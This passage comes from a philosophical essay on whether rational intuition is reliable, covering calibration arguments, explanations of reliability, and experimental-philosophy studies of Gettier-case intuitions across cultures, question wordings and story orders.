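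Schwarz objects that this principle does not guarantee that most beliefs are true. People may have far more opinions than knowledge, even when they know as much as they could. When a reader pointed out that Williamson claims only a "mild tendency" for beliefs to be true, Schwarz answered that a tendency compatible with nearly all beliefs being false would not be much help. Even a guarantee that most beliefs are true would not show that people are any good at probability.

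Williamson's warning works better against the argument from fallibility, which applies to every judgement, than against evidence that people are bad at a particular task. If researchers found that people are wrong about infinite collections 40 per cent of the time, nobody would have to doubt their judgement that the shops are open. Williamson has compared philosophers to eyewitnesses, who often contradict each other but whom it would be foolish to ignore altogether. That is true, but police forces have also had to change how they use eyewitnesses. Many now have line-ups run by an officer who does not know which person is the suspect and so cannot give the witness hints.

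In a 2024 book, Williamson argued that philosophers have accepted some false counterexamples because they relied on quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025) sees a tension between the book's treatment of "data" and Williamson's earlier account of evidence. Whether or not the two are consistent, Williamson accepts in the book that some kinds of judgement go wrong in predictable ways, as a sensible version of the track-record argument requires.

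### What the record licenses

The old beliefs about curves, sizes and space were right, or nearly right, about the cases people had met, and wrong about cases far outside their experience. Naive comprehension, too, causes no trouble with properties like being red. These failures are therefore good evidence against relying on intuition alone for a claim about *every* curve or *every* property when one can think only of familiar examples. A false claim of this kind is quite likely to seem true, because none of its exceptions come to mind.

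Past failures of intuition give much less reason to doubt modus ponens or small sums. Mathematicians relied on simple logic and arithmetic to expose those failures, and people have used small sums countless times without finding one false.

When intuition conflicts with a well-supported scientific theory, the theory usually deserves more trust. In *Trumping Naturalism Revisited*, Paseau (2024) examines the Track Record Argument that we should accept science's confident answers because science has done better than philosophy where the two have conflicted. This is a good reason to believe physicists about the geometry of space, but it does not help with questions science has not answered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, direct conflicts between rational intuition and other sources are also few, if any.

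Intuition may deserve less weight than perception even where nothing contradicts it. Most people at first say that they may not push a heavy man into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five people. But they accept turning the trolley onto a side track where it will kill two, or knocking it off the rails with another trolley, even if two people on board will die. After thinking about cases like these, many come to accept pushing the man. It is hard to imagine made-up stories leading anyone to give up what she has just seen. If a theory implied that bumblebees cannot fly, we would look at a bumblebee and reject the theory. By contrast, Brian Weatherson suggested in 2003 that we might keep the old definition of knowledge despite Gettier's counterexamples, because it is simple and fits so many of our other intuitions.

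Moral mistakes do not require us to suspend every moral belief either. In Cato Unbound's *Some Opening Replies* (2013), Huemer considers the objection that people in some societies attacked and enslaved others without any good reason. He thinks that only a moral sceptic, or someone very close to being one, would conclude that we do not know whether those practices were bad. He is right that we know slavery was bad, but we also have arguments against it and evidence about people's abilities. A slave-owner could have dismissed doubts about his own convictions in the same way, so Huemer's reply does not protect a moral intuition that has no other support.

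The intuition that Smith does not know is harder to classify. It concerns an everyday kind of situation and is not a sweeping generalisation, so it does not much resemble most of the known failures. But no proof or measurement has confirmed a verdict of this sort, so it lacks arithmetic's record of success. The history of failed intuitions gives Gettier's readers little reason to change their minds, but they are not justified in being as sure of their verdict as they are that 7 + 5 = 12.

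## Whether the reliability of intuition can be checked or explained

Cummins (1998) argues in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that philosophers should give no weight to intuitions about philosophical questions, because nobody can calibrate them. Calibrating a source of belief means testing it against results obtained independently of it. For example, when Galileo reported in 1610 that he had seen mountains on the Moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether his telescope had created them. They could find out by pointing the telescope at things of known size, shape and colour and seeing how it distorted them.

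### Cummins's telescope

Philosophers often adjust a theory to fit their intuitions about cases, and sometimes dismiss an intuition because it conflicts with an otherwise good theory. They call this method reflective equilibrium. Cummins thinks it gets its authority from its resemblance to science, where researchers adjust theories to observations and sometimes dismiss an odd reading as noise. But scientists can calibrate the instruments that produce their readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his argument as follows:

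1. A person is justified in believing what a source delivers only if she has independent justification for believing that the source is reliable.
2. Nobody has independent justification for believing that intuition is reliable.
3. So nobody is justified in believing what intuition delivers.

Cummins supports premise 2 by asking where a tester could get the correct answers. Irikefe considers three options in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. The tester could ask experts, but nobody has calibrated their intuitions either. She could use only cases on which everybody agrees, but then everybody would pass and the test would be pointless. Finally, she could use a finished theory of knowledge that did not rest on intuition, but anyone who had such a theory could consult it instead, so intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

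This last step does not follow, because a theory can be useful for testing before it is finished. We can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then trust it at temperatures in between. Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues similarly argued in 2012 that Cummins had overlooked "extrapolative calibration", in which we test a source where we can and then trust it in cases we can't test. Galileo had to extrapolate in this way, because he could check his telescope against towers on Earth but not against mountains on the Moon. His opponent Martin Horky exploited the possibility that it worked differently on the heavens. Weinberg and his colleagues thought that philosophers did not yet have a fruitful way of extrapolating, while Irikefe thinks they already do.

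Premise 1 leads to the same kind of regress as the argument from fallibility, because every check comes from a source that would itself need checking. An optician who tests your eyesight has to see the chart herself, and anyone who tested her eyes had to see a chart too. Cummins cannot accept the resulting scepticism, because he wants to contrast intuition with scientific observation.

### Sight, touch and consequences

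Brian Weatherson pointed out in 2003 that perception divides into several senses, which we can use to check one another. It is hard to see how to divide intuitions into similar groups. Irikefe answers that nobody has calibrated touch or smell either, so using them to check sight is like using one uncalibrated thermometer to calibrate another.

If a mercury thermometer and a platinum one agree to within a tenth of a degree every day for a year, that is a good reason to trust both, even if nobody has calibrated either. It would be a strange coincidence if they always went wrong by the same amount. Irikefe is right that such agreement would not satisfy premise 1, but it still gives sight some support that most philosophical intuitions lack.

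We can check some intuitions with our senses. Someone who has the intuition that 7 + 5 = 12 can count seven apples and five pears, although counting cannot show that seven and five *must* make twelve. But she cannot use her senses to check whether Smith, in Gettier's example, knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because Smith is imaginary.

The philosopher Avner Baz has a different worry about imaginary cases. If I tell you that a colleague knows about tomorrow's meeting, and she doesn't turn up because nobody told her, you can complain that I misled you. But if you misjudge Smith's case, Baz wrote in 2023, you risk only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus".

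Irikefe replies that having something at stake can make people's judgements worse. In 2017 Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was bigger. The Trump photograph was visibly half empty, but 15 per cent of Trump voters chose it, compared with 3 per cent of people who had not voted. This shows that practical consequences do not guarantee accuracy. But anyone who doubts the answer can count the people in the photographs, and there is no similar way to check whether Smith knows. Irikefe is probably right to doubt that counting would persuade loyal supporters, but it would settle the matter for everyone else.

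### Detecting and correcting errors

Weinberg had proposed a less demanding test in 2007. He asked whether we have ways to detect and correct a source's errors, and called a source "hopeful" if we do and "hopeless" if we don't. In his view, nobody should trust a hopeless source, even if it happens to be reliable. Seeger, in *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, lists Weinberg's four signs of hopefulness, all of which sight has:

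- External corroboration, meaning that other sources agree with it. You can touch and smell the glass of wine that you see.
- Internal coherence, meaning that its results agree with one another. The glass is still there when you look again.
- Detectability of margins, meaning that we can tell when mistakes are likely. We know not to trust our eyes in fog.
- Theoretical illumination, meaning that we understand how it works and why it goes wrong. We know why a straight stick looks bent in water.

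Weinberg thinks philosophers' use of intuition fails on all four counts. He exempts logic, mathematics and ordinary judgements about whether a concept applies to a particular thing, and objects mainly to intuitions about "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched" cases. It is unclear whether Gettier's case is one of these, because it involves ordinary job applicants with coins in their pockets but depends on an unusual coincidence.

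Thomas Grundmann replied in 2010 that a source can provide evidence without being hopeful. Small children, for example, seem to have reason to believe what they see before they can detect any illusions. Grundmann also argued that, on some plausible assumptions, intuitions come close to being hopeful if they are reliable. Weinberg's complaint would then depend on whether intuitions are unstable, which researchers can investigate by experiment. Reliable intuitions would mostly agree with one another, but so would intuitions that shared a bias, so agreement alone would not show that intuitions are reliable.

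Seeger focuses on external corroboration and presents Weinberg with a dilemma. If corroboration must be direct, as when you touch the glass you see, then intuitions in logic fail too, because nothing but intuition seems to confirm directly that if P, then not not-P. If it can also be indirect, Seeger argues, people corroborate philosophical intuitions by using them successfully outside philosophy, just as Weinberg says scientists corroborate mathematics by using it successfully in almost everything they do. Moral intuitions guide the law, and biologists have benefited from a distinction the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984. If a sieve lets through only the smallest balls, and all the smallest balls are green, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. Biologists can likewise ask which of an animal's traits natural selection favoured and which merely came along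 with them.

Sober's distinction is a good example because biologists can find out whether it helps them explain what they observe. The law is a worse example because mistakes are harder to detect. A bridge may fall down if engineers get their arithmetic wrong, but a legal code based on false moral intuitions may run smoothly for centuries, as the laws of slave-owning societies did. People who share the intuitions will also think the code is a success. Seeger therefore shows that some philosophical intuitions have indirect support, but not that they have nearly as much as mathematics does.

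Weinberg's *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy* makes the milder claim that philosophers need some scientific methods to detect their own biases. This claim does not require them to certify every intuition before using it, so it avoids the regress that defeats Cummins's premise 1.

### Shared observations and disputed intuitions

According to Ash and Clarke-Doane's *Intuition and Observation*, mathematicians seem to have the best claim to reliable intuitions, but they have a problem that observers do not. The paper starts from Bertrand Russell's idea, later championed by Kurt Gödel, that mathematicians accept axioms because the axioms imply things that already seem true, much as physicists accept laws of nature because the laws account for their observations. On this view, intuitions are the data for mathematics.

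The axiom of choice shows how intuitions can conflict. It implies that any two sets are either the same size or one is larger than the other, which seems obviously true. It also implies the Banach-Tarski theorem, that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls the same size as the original, which seems obviously false. A mathematician could replace the axiom with a weaker one that allows only a limited range of choices, or she could keep it and revise her intuitions about space. Which option fits her intuitions best depends on which intuitions she has and how strong they are.

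Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that mathematicians do not agree on these data the way scientists agree on observations. Physicists who think that dark matter makes up a quarter of the universe accept the same measurements as those who think there is none. At one workshop on quantum mechanics, 13 experts voted for the Copenhagen interpretation, 8 for many-worlds and 9 for other views, while 18 chose none of these or were undecided. They agreed on the experimental results but not on what underlies them. In mathematics, by contrast, the logician Thomas Forster writes that people on opposite sides of the dispute over the axiom of choice "have agreed to differ", and the mathematician Doron Zeilberger even denies that every whole number has a successor.

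A colour-blind scientist accepts that she is colour-blind and does not think her colleagues are hallucinating, whereas mathematicians with unusual intuitions rarely think anything is wrong with them. Ash and Clarke-Doane also suspect that these intuitions often depend on where people studied and who taught them.

Their evidence consists mostly of quotations from mathematicians and logicians about which axioms they accept. As they admit, people with the same intuitions can disagree about axioms. A defender and an opponent of the axiom of choice might both find the principle about the sizes of sets obvious and the doubled ball absurd, and disagree only about which intuition to give up, which would produce the same data. This explanation does not work everywhere, since the logician Harvey Friedman reports that many mathematicians have no direct intuitions at all about complicated sets of real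 numbers. The contrast with observation is therefore convincing for advanced set theory, but much less so for small sums, where a few dissenters reject what nearly everyone finds obvious because of their philosophical theories.

### Harman on moral intuitions

Even without independent checks, an explanation of how intuitions could be connected with the truth would help. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral intuitions have no such connection. Suppose a physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes a proton that left the trail. Now suppose you hear about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and this seems wrong to you. Your upbringing and psychology explain your reaction. Harman thinks that whether the killing really would be wrong is "totally irrelevant" to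 the explanation, so your reaction is not evidence that it would be.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1984 that moral facts often do help explain moral judgements. If a cruel act had not been wrong, it would have had to differ in some other way, perhaps by hurting nobody, and then we would not have thought it wrong. This argument is plausible for acts that people have witnessed, but it is less clear how to apply it to an imaginary surgeon or to intuitions outside morality.

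Harman's argument relies on the principle that we should believe only what helps to explain our judgements. Pust rejects this principle as self-defeating and adds that it conflicts with examples such as our belief that a square cannot have five sides. We seem at least as justified in believing this as in believing most of what we observe, whether or not the fact about squares helps to explain anybody's state of mind.

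Later critics, including Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke, have defended more cautious versions of Harman's argument. They can allow that a moral intuition gives a person prima facie justification, but argue that she loses it when she learns that she can adequately explain her intuition without assuming that it is true. Pust's examples are less damaging to these versions, because someone who finds it obvious that squares have four sides may never have learned anything about why she finds it obvious.

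### Reliability about abstract things

Paul Benacerraf raised a related problem about mathematics in 1973. If numbers are abstract objects, they are not located anywhere and do not cause anything. Benacerraf thought that knowledge requires a causal connection with what makes a belief true, so he could not see how anyone knows anything about numbers. Most philosophers have since rejected causal theories of knowledge, but in 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without one. He compared mathematicians to someone whose beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects him with the village. Such a correlation needs an explanation, and if none is possible, we should doubt that the correlation exists. Applied to intuition, the argument is:

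1. If we have good reason to think that nothing explains why our intuitions are reliable, then we are not justified in relying on them.
2. We have good reason to think that nothing explains this.
3. So we are not justified in relying on them.

Sight differs from intuition because we know roughly how light from an object affects the eye and why animals that saw well survived. Ash and Clarke-Doane consider whether evolution could also have made our ancestors reliable about arithmetic. If there was one lion to the left and another to the right, realising that there were two lions helped them survive. But this inference relies on a truth of logic about lions, which does not refer to numbers as objects. It is unclear why true beliefs about abstract objects such as numbers would have helped anyone survive.

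Pust asks what sort of explanation Field wants. Perhaps it has to show that our intuitions would have been different if the facts had been. But 7 + 5 could not have been anything other than 12, so it makes little sense to ask what would have seemed true to us if the sum had been different. If justification required this sort of explanation, nobody would be justified in believing any necessary truth.

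If an explanation only has to make our reliability less mysterious, Pust thinks we can give one in two parts. The first is a psychological explanation of why it seems to us that 7 + 5 = 12, and the second is that this proposition is necessarily true. So anything that gave us this intuition was bound to give us a true one.

We could explain why people have a certain intuition, and why the proposition they intuit is necessarily true, without explaining why the two match. Suppose a faulty printer produces a page of random digits that turn out to be the first thousand digits of pi. A technician can explain exactly why the printer produced those digits, and pi could not have had any others, but the match is still a coincidence.

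Pust also replies that although the printer could easily have printed different digits, it isn't clear that a creature could have intuitions that generally contradicted ours. On Bealer's account, for example, anyone who fully possesses a concept must tend to have correct intuitions about it. Pust adds that Field's side would need to rely on intuition to claim that such a creature is possible. But the disputes among set theorists suggest that we could easily have had different intuitions about the axiom of choice, so this reply may help most with elementary propositions that everybody accepts.

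Sharon Street argued that evolution shaped our moral judgements without regard to whether they were true. In reply, philosophers who believe in objective moral facts have tried to explain reliability in a different way, by looking for a "third factor" that connects the judgements with the facts even though neither causes the other. David Enoch, for instance, suggested in 2010 that survival is usually good. On his account, natural selection favoured creatures that believed this, because they tried harder to survive. Evolution therefore pushed our ancestors towards a true belief, even though its truth played no part. Other versions start from the claim that pleasure is usually good, or that there are moral limits on how anyone may treat creatures with minds like ours.

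An obvious criticism is that these explanations assume moral claims of the kind in dispute. Charles Darwin remarked that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could argue that killing brothers is right, that selection favoured creatures who thought so, and that evolution had therefore made them reliable. A defender of Enoch can answer that biologists also take observations for granted when they explain why eyesight is reliable. They do, but their explanation includes the objects that people see, which cause the seeing. Enoch's account explains our reliability if we are right that survival is good, but gives us no further reason to believe that it is.

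Ash and Clarke-Doane would explain the reliability of intuition by revising our view of what the facts are. Euclid's parallel postulate is true of lines in flat space and false of lines in Lobachevsky's geometry, so two people with opposite intuitions about it could both be right, about different kinds of line. Perhaps the axiom of choice is likewise true of some set-like things and false of others. If people's intuitions determine which of these things they are thinking about, those intuitions will mostly be true. We would still have to decide which concept to use for a given purpose.

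This would solve Field's problem, but it would have a serious drawback, since they extend the proposal to philosophy generally. If it covered knowledge too, someone who thought that Smith knows could be right about one relation and Gettier right about another, so Gettier's intuition would be true but would no longer show that the other person was wrong.

### Using intuition to defend intuition

Rationalists who defend intuition by appealing to intuitions about what justifies beliefs seem to argue in a circle, like a fortune-teller who consults her crystal ball to show that it is accurate. BonJour concedes, in a passage that Morlock (2006) quotes, that any general a priori argument for rationalism would beg the question. He thinks an empirical argument would be circular too, because drawing general conclusions from observations already requires a priori justification.

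Pust answers that any defence of a basic source must be circular, which applies to sight and memory as much as to intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that intuition has an advantage over sight, because it can seem to someone, on reflection, that having an intuition gives her a reason for belief, whereas nobody *sees* that seeing something gives her a reason to believe it.

Pust also distinguishes his defence from bootstrapping, a form of circular reasoning that many philosophers reject. Suppose a driver reads her fuel gauge every morning, believes whatever it shows, and records that the gauge was right. After a year she concludes from this record that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Pust's premise is that having an intuition justifies a belief, which seems true to him when he considers the matter. He does not argue from a record of his own intuitions.

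This makes his defence different from the driver's, but less clearly different from the fortune-teller's. Her ball might show the sentence "Whatever this ball shows is a reason for belief", and she could cite it without mentioning the ball's past record. The ball is discredited because its predictions fail when we test them. A source whose results implied that it was worthless would be in trouble, so it counts for something that intuition's results don't imply this, though many worthless sources could pass the same test.

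Stoutenburg argues that Pust defeats radical scepticism about reason but not a more modest kind. Someone could consistently trust a privileged class of a priori propositions, perhaps including some about justification, and still doubt intuitions about free will or infinite sets.

### Casullo's proposal

Rationalists could avoid the circle by following Casullo's advice to look for empirical evidence that intuitions are reliable. Casullo thinks such evidence could support rationalism by empiricists' own standards, since both sides accept experience as a source of evidence. Empiricists accept no other source, so they cannot give a non-circular argument that experience is reliable.

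Before testing whether intuition is reliable, rationalists would have to agree on what it is. Casullo finds that some describe it as an insight into properties, others as an inability to conceive that a proposition is false, and others as an inclination to believe a proposition that comes from understanding it. They would also have to list the full range of beliefs that intuition supposedly justifies, including the discredited ones, and examine mathematics, morality and other subjects separately. Psychologists could then look for the processes that produce intuitions, and perhaps explain why they lead to true beliefs.

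BonJour objected that empirical support for the reliability of intuition would make the resulting justification empirical. Casullo replies that this confuses two beliefs. A girl's intuition alone can justify her belief that 7 + 5 = 12. She would not need to know about the experimental evidence, which would support a philosopher's belief that intuitions like hers justify beliefs.

Pust thinks that an empiricist could accept all the evidence that intuitions are reliable and still hold that an intuition justifies a belief only when the person also has such empirical evidence. A rationalist says that the intuition is enough by itself. Pust compares this to a dispute about testimony. Some philosophers think we should believe what people tell us only because experience has shown that people usually tell the truth. More evidence of people's honesty would not refute this view, since the view requires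 such evidence.

He also doubts that the evidence would cover enough subjects. Researchers could compare intuitions about arithmetic with the results of counting, but many empiricists deny that we can learn anything from experience about what is morally right or what is merely possible. They would not accept that anyone had independently checked intuitions about those subjects.

Pust is right that a successful test would not force an empiricist to become a rationalist. But most people who wonder whether to rely on an intuition want to know whether it is likely to be true, and the test would help them whichever theory of justification is correct. At present, they could expect intuitions about small sums to pass, but there is no agreed way to test Gettier's verdict about Smith.

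## What experiments show about variation in intuitions

Researchers can at least find out who shares Gettier's verdict that Smith lacks knowledge. Whether Smith has knowledge does not depend on where the reader grew up or which story she read just before, so if her answer depends on these things, she has a reason to doubt it even without an independent check.

### The stolen Buick

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University and asked whether the person in each story "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He is unaware that someone stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob has a justified true belief, but most philosophers would say that he does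 not know.

Of 66 students with a Western background, 49 (74 per cent) answered "only believes", compared with 10 of 23 students with an East Asian background (43 per cent) and 9 of 23 whose families came from the Indian subcontinent (39 per cent). The researchers had expected East Asians to answer differently, because psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. Bob's belief is very similar to ordinary knowledge, but the car that caused it is not the car that makes it true. The researchers had made no prediction about the South Asian students.

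They also used the Truetemp case, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer devised as an objection to reliability theories of knowledge like Kornblith's. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, though he has no idea this has happened. He believes that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Among Westerners, 32 per cent said that Charles knows this, compared with 12 per cent of East Asians. When the story instead had the elders of the community send scientists to do the rewiring, the figures were 35 and 25 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers took this as a sign that East Asians care more about whether a community approves of a way of forming beliefs. But only 20 East Asian students answered the version with the elders, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

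Intuitions also seemed to vary with education. The researchers stopped adults on the street and asked them about Jim, who believes on good evidence that nicotine alone does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they did not. Of the 24 people who had never been to college, 12 said that Jim knows that nicotine alone does not cause cancer. Only 6 of the 35 who had been to college agreed.

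One story produced almost no disagreement. Dave sometimes has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and he is right about half the time. Hardly anyone in any group said that, when he is right, he knew the coin would land heads.

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich called their results preliminary, but they drew the bold conclusion that a philosopher who consults "our" intuitions to find out what knowledge requires may only be describing how educated Westerners tend to think. They suggested asking such a philosopher whose intuitions "our" refers to.

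### Attempts to repeat the result

In a group of 23, one student's answer changes the percentage by more than four points, and the true figure for the population could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Philosophers nevertheless spent the next decade arguing about what the cultural difference meant, and many cited it as an established fact.

Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the experiments in classes at the London School of Economics and with volunteers online, publishing the results as *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2015). Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, gave the story about Bob, word for word, to 202 Yale students in return for candy. These are the proportions who answered that Bob "only believes":

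| Sample | East Asian | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, the original study | 10 of 23 (43%) | 49 of 66 (74%) |
| London classes | 30 of 41 (73%) | 67 of 79 (85%) |
| Online volunteers | 28 of 36 (78%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Yale | 70 of 82 (85%) | 50 of 58 (86%) |

In the three later samples together, 81 per cent of East Asians and 83 per cent of Westerners denied that Bob knows. The South Asian result also failed to replicate in the London classes, where 29 of 34 South Asian students denied that he knows. Seyedsayamdost did find a gap in another online sample, but that sample included only 15 South Asians.

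The differences by education were just as unreliable. Answers about Jim's story now barely differed by education: 18 per cent of people without college and 16 per cent of those with it said that he knows. In the same sample, people without college were about twice as likely as the others to say that Bob knows, but in the next sample they were less likely to say so.

One objection to the Yale study is that its East Asian students may have been thoroughly Westernised. Kim and Yuan found that the students' first language made no difference: 87 per cent of the native English speakers and 84 per cent of the others denied that Bob knows. The Rutgers students were also living in the north-eastern United States, so Westernisation cannot explain why the two studies disagree. But neither study could show what people in East Asia think.

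### The same case in other languages

Stich, one of the original researchers, then helped run much better tests. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one of their stories, Paul's wife has not come home from work. He rings a hospital, learns that it has admitted a patient with her name, and rushes there. The patient is another woman, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital after a heart attack.

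The researchers asked in two ways whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital. One was a yes-or-no question. The other offered a choice between saying that he knows and saying that he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know. People sometimes use "know" for a strong feeling, as when someone at a racetrack says "I just knew that horse would win", and the second question was meant to rule out that sense of the word.

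On the second question, between 65 and 95 per cent of participants in each country denied knowledge in each of two Gettier stories. On the plain question, most of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said that the person did know. The researchers suspect that this is because the Bengali verb *jáná* covers some of what English speakers call believing. Whichever question they answered, people in all four countries were much less likely to deny knowledge in an ordinary case, in which a man looks at a red table in good light. The wording of the second question alone therefore cannot explain why so many people denied knowledge in the Gettier stories.

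Machery, Stich and colleagues, in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), gave Paul's story to people at 24 sites who spoke 17 languages. They analysed the answers of 2,230 people, leaving out those who misunderstood the story or thought that Paul's belief was unjustified. On the second question, roughly 70 to 90 per cent denied that Paul had knowledge at 23 of the sites, including one with Nasa people in Colombia, who live in a non-industrial society. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much.

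Answers to the plain question were less consistent. Significantly fewer than half denied knowledge in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins. No theory of culture explains why France and Iran would fall on one side and Portugal and China on the other. More likely, people use their words for knowing loosely, and in different ways in different places. Still, the measured share of people with Gettier's intuition depends on the question asked, so any report of that share should include the question.

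The newest large study shows how much intuitions also depend on the story. In 2024 Hall and colleagues reported on 4,826 people in 19 countries and territories, who read about someone identifying a squirrel, a barn or a diamond. Each story had three versions: an ordinary one in which the person is right without any special luck, a lucky one in which she picks out a genuine object among convincing fakes, and one in which she is wrong. The table gives the percentages of participants who said that the person knows.

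| Story | Ordinary | Lucky | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

In every story, adding luck made people less willing to say that someone had knowledge, by between 11 and 17 points. Changing the story from one about a squirrel to one about a diamond made a much bigger difference. Even in the version without luck, only about a third of people thought that the woman with the diamond knew what it was, perhaps because they doubt that anyone can recognise a diamond by looking.

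Hall and colleagues found no variation in intuitions between the places where they collected data. This is reassuring, but most participants were in Europe, North America or Australia, and only 3 per cent were in Taiwan or Singapore. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who sees a real barn among fake ones knows that it is a barn, so it is not surprising that other people disagree too.

### Order and wording

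Like a person's background, the order in which she reads the stories ought not to affect her answer. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested whether it does. They asked students to rate on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. Some read about Charles first. Others had just read about Dave and his coin, or about a woman who learns from a good scientific journal that mixing two disinfectants makes a poisonous gas. Compared with students who read about Charles first, those who had just read about Dave were more willing to say that Charles knows, and those who had just read about the woman were less willing.

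Jennifer Wright found a similar effect in 2010, but the order of the stories did not change people's answers about clear cases, such as the coin and the journal. People were also more confident in those answers than in their answers about Charles. Earlier researchers had not looked for this pattern. Wright concluded that we can tell to some extent by introspection which of our intuitions are stable. If she is right, this partly answers Weinberg's complaint that philosophers cannot tell when their intuitions are likely to go wrong.

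Some irrelevant influences persist, however, even among confident people. When Machery and colleagues looked only at people who were more than 66 per cent certain of their answers about Paul, the differences between sites and between personality types were much the same as in the full sample. In 2021 Adrian Ziółkowski reported failing to replicate the effect of order on the Truetemp case, so the standard example of an unstable intuition may be less unstable than philosophers thought.

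The evidence for order effects is stronger for moral cases, and it covers professional philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) compared more than 300 philosophers with other academics and with non-academics, using familiar kinds of cases such as turning a runaway trolley and pushing a man in front of it. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that it is worse to harm someone as a means of doing good than as a side effect. This is alarming because many of them must have taught that doctrine.

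In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effect of wording too. Suppose a disease will kill 600 people unless we act. One programme will save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme. But when told instead that 400 people will *die* under the first programme, many switch to the gamble, although only the wording has changed. Philosophers switched too. Making them wait and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. It was no smaller among those who said that they were experts on these issues or that they already had a stable opinion.

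### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Researchers still dispute whether these effects are typical. In 2018 Florian Cova and a large team reported their attempts to repeat 40 studies in experimental philosophy, and about 70 per cent succeeded. In a similar project in psychology a few years earlier, less than 40 per cent had succeeded.

The 70 per cent replication rate is good news for experimental philosophers, but it does not measure how stable intuitions are. Most of the 40 studies tested whether people judge a case differently when its details change, as they should. According to an analysis in *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, studies of this kind replicate very well, while studies of individual differences and of context often fail to. A critic quoted there objects that the project included very few studies comparing groups of people, and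 that such studies look for smaller effects, which a replication can easily miss. Kim and Yuan had earlier calculated from a list of replications that 85 per cent of studies claiming a difference between groups had failed to replicate, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. The gap is large, but researchers may have chosen to repeat claims they already doubted.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), Joshua Knobe argues that the early experimental philosophers, himself included, were wrong to think that intuitions are unstable, and that two decades of data now point the other way. A later study by Kim and Yuan, *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, illustrates this stability. It started from an odd American finding. When Abigail sees a striped animal at the zoo and says that it is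 a zebra, 78 per cent of Americans say that she knows. When she sees a man with a lottery ticket and says that it is a losing ticket, only 11 per cent say that she knows, although a ticket is almost certain to lose. Kim and Yuan found the same contrast in South Korea and Taiwan, where just one participant thought that Abigail knew about the ticket. It would be surprising to find such an odd pattern in all three places if intuitions about knowledge depended on local culture.

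Stich and Machery (2023) reply in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* that Knobe is "seriously mistaken" and has given a misleading picture of the research. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they accuse him of relying on a selective sample of studies.

Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. Suppose that all John has heard about Gödel is that he discovered the theorem. Kripke thought it obvious that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about the thief and not about Schmidt. In 2004 Machery, Stich and two colleagues found that American students gave Kripke's answer 57 per cent of the time and students in Hong Kong only 32 per cent. Unlike the result about Bob and the Buick, this difference has survived several replications.

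Personality seems to matter too. People who described themselves as conscientious were less likely to share Gettier's intuition about Paul. Machery and colleagues estimate that if 80 per cent of the least conscientious people had the intuition, about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would. Men and women did not differ, contrary to an earlier suggestion by Stich and Wesley Buckwalter.

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replies that even the findings Stich and Machery cite are surprisingly robust, because the core finding tends to appear in every demographic group despite the differences between groups.

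Part of the trouble is that Knobe is mostly interested in patterns across cases, which can be stable even when verdicts on a particular case vary. In a second version of the zebra story, Abigail sees the animal in a field. Most Americans and Taiwanese still said that she knows, but fewer than half of the Koreans did. The pattern held, since Koreans still credited her with knowledge of the zebra more often than of the ticket. But a philosopher who wants to use "Abigail knows that it is a zebra" as a premise needs a verdict on that case, which can't be inferred from the pattern.

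The evidence on Gettier's verdict favors Knobe's view that intuitions are stable. The original cultural difference has almost disappeared, and the 2024 data show no sign of a new one. But Stich and Machery are right that intuitions about names like "Gödel" vary. So it makes little sense to ask whether "philosophical intuitions" as a whole are stable, just as it made little sense to ask for a single error rate covering small sums and infinite sets.

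### Whether survey answers are rational intuitions

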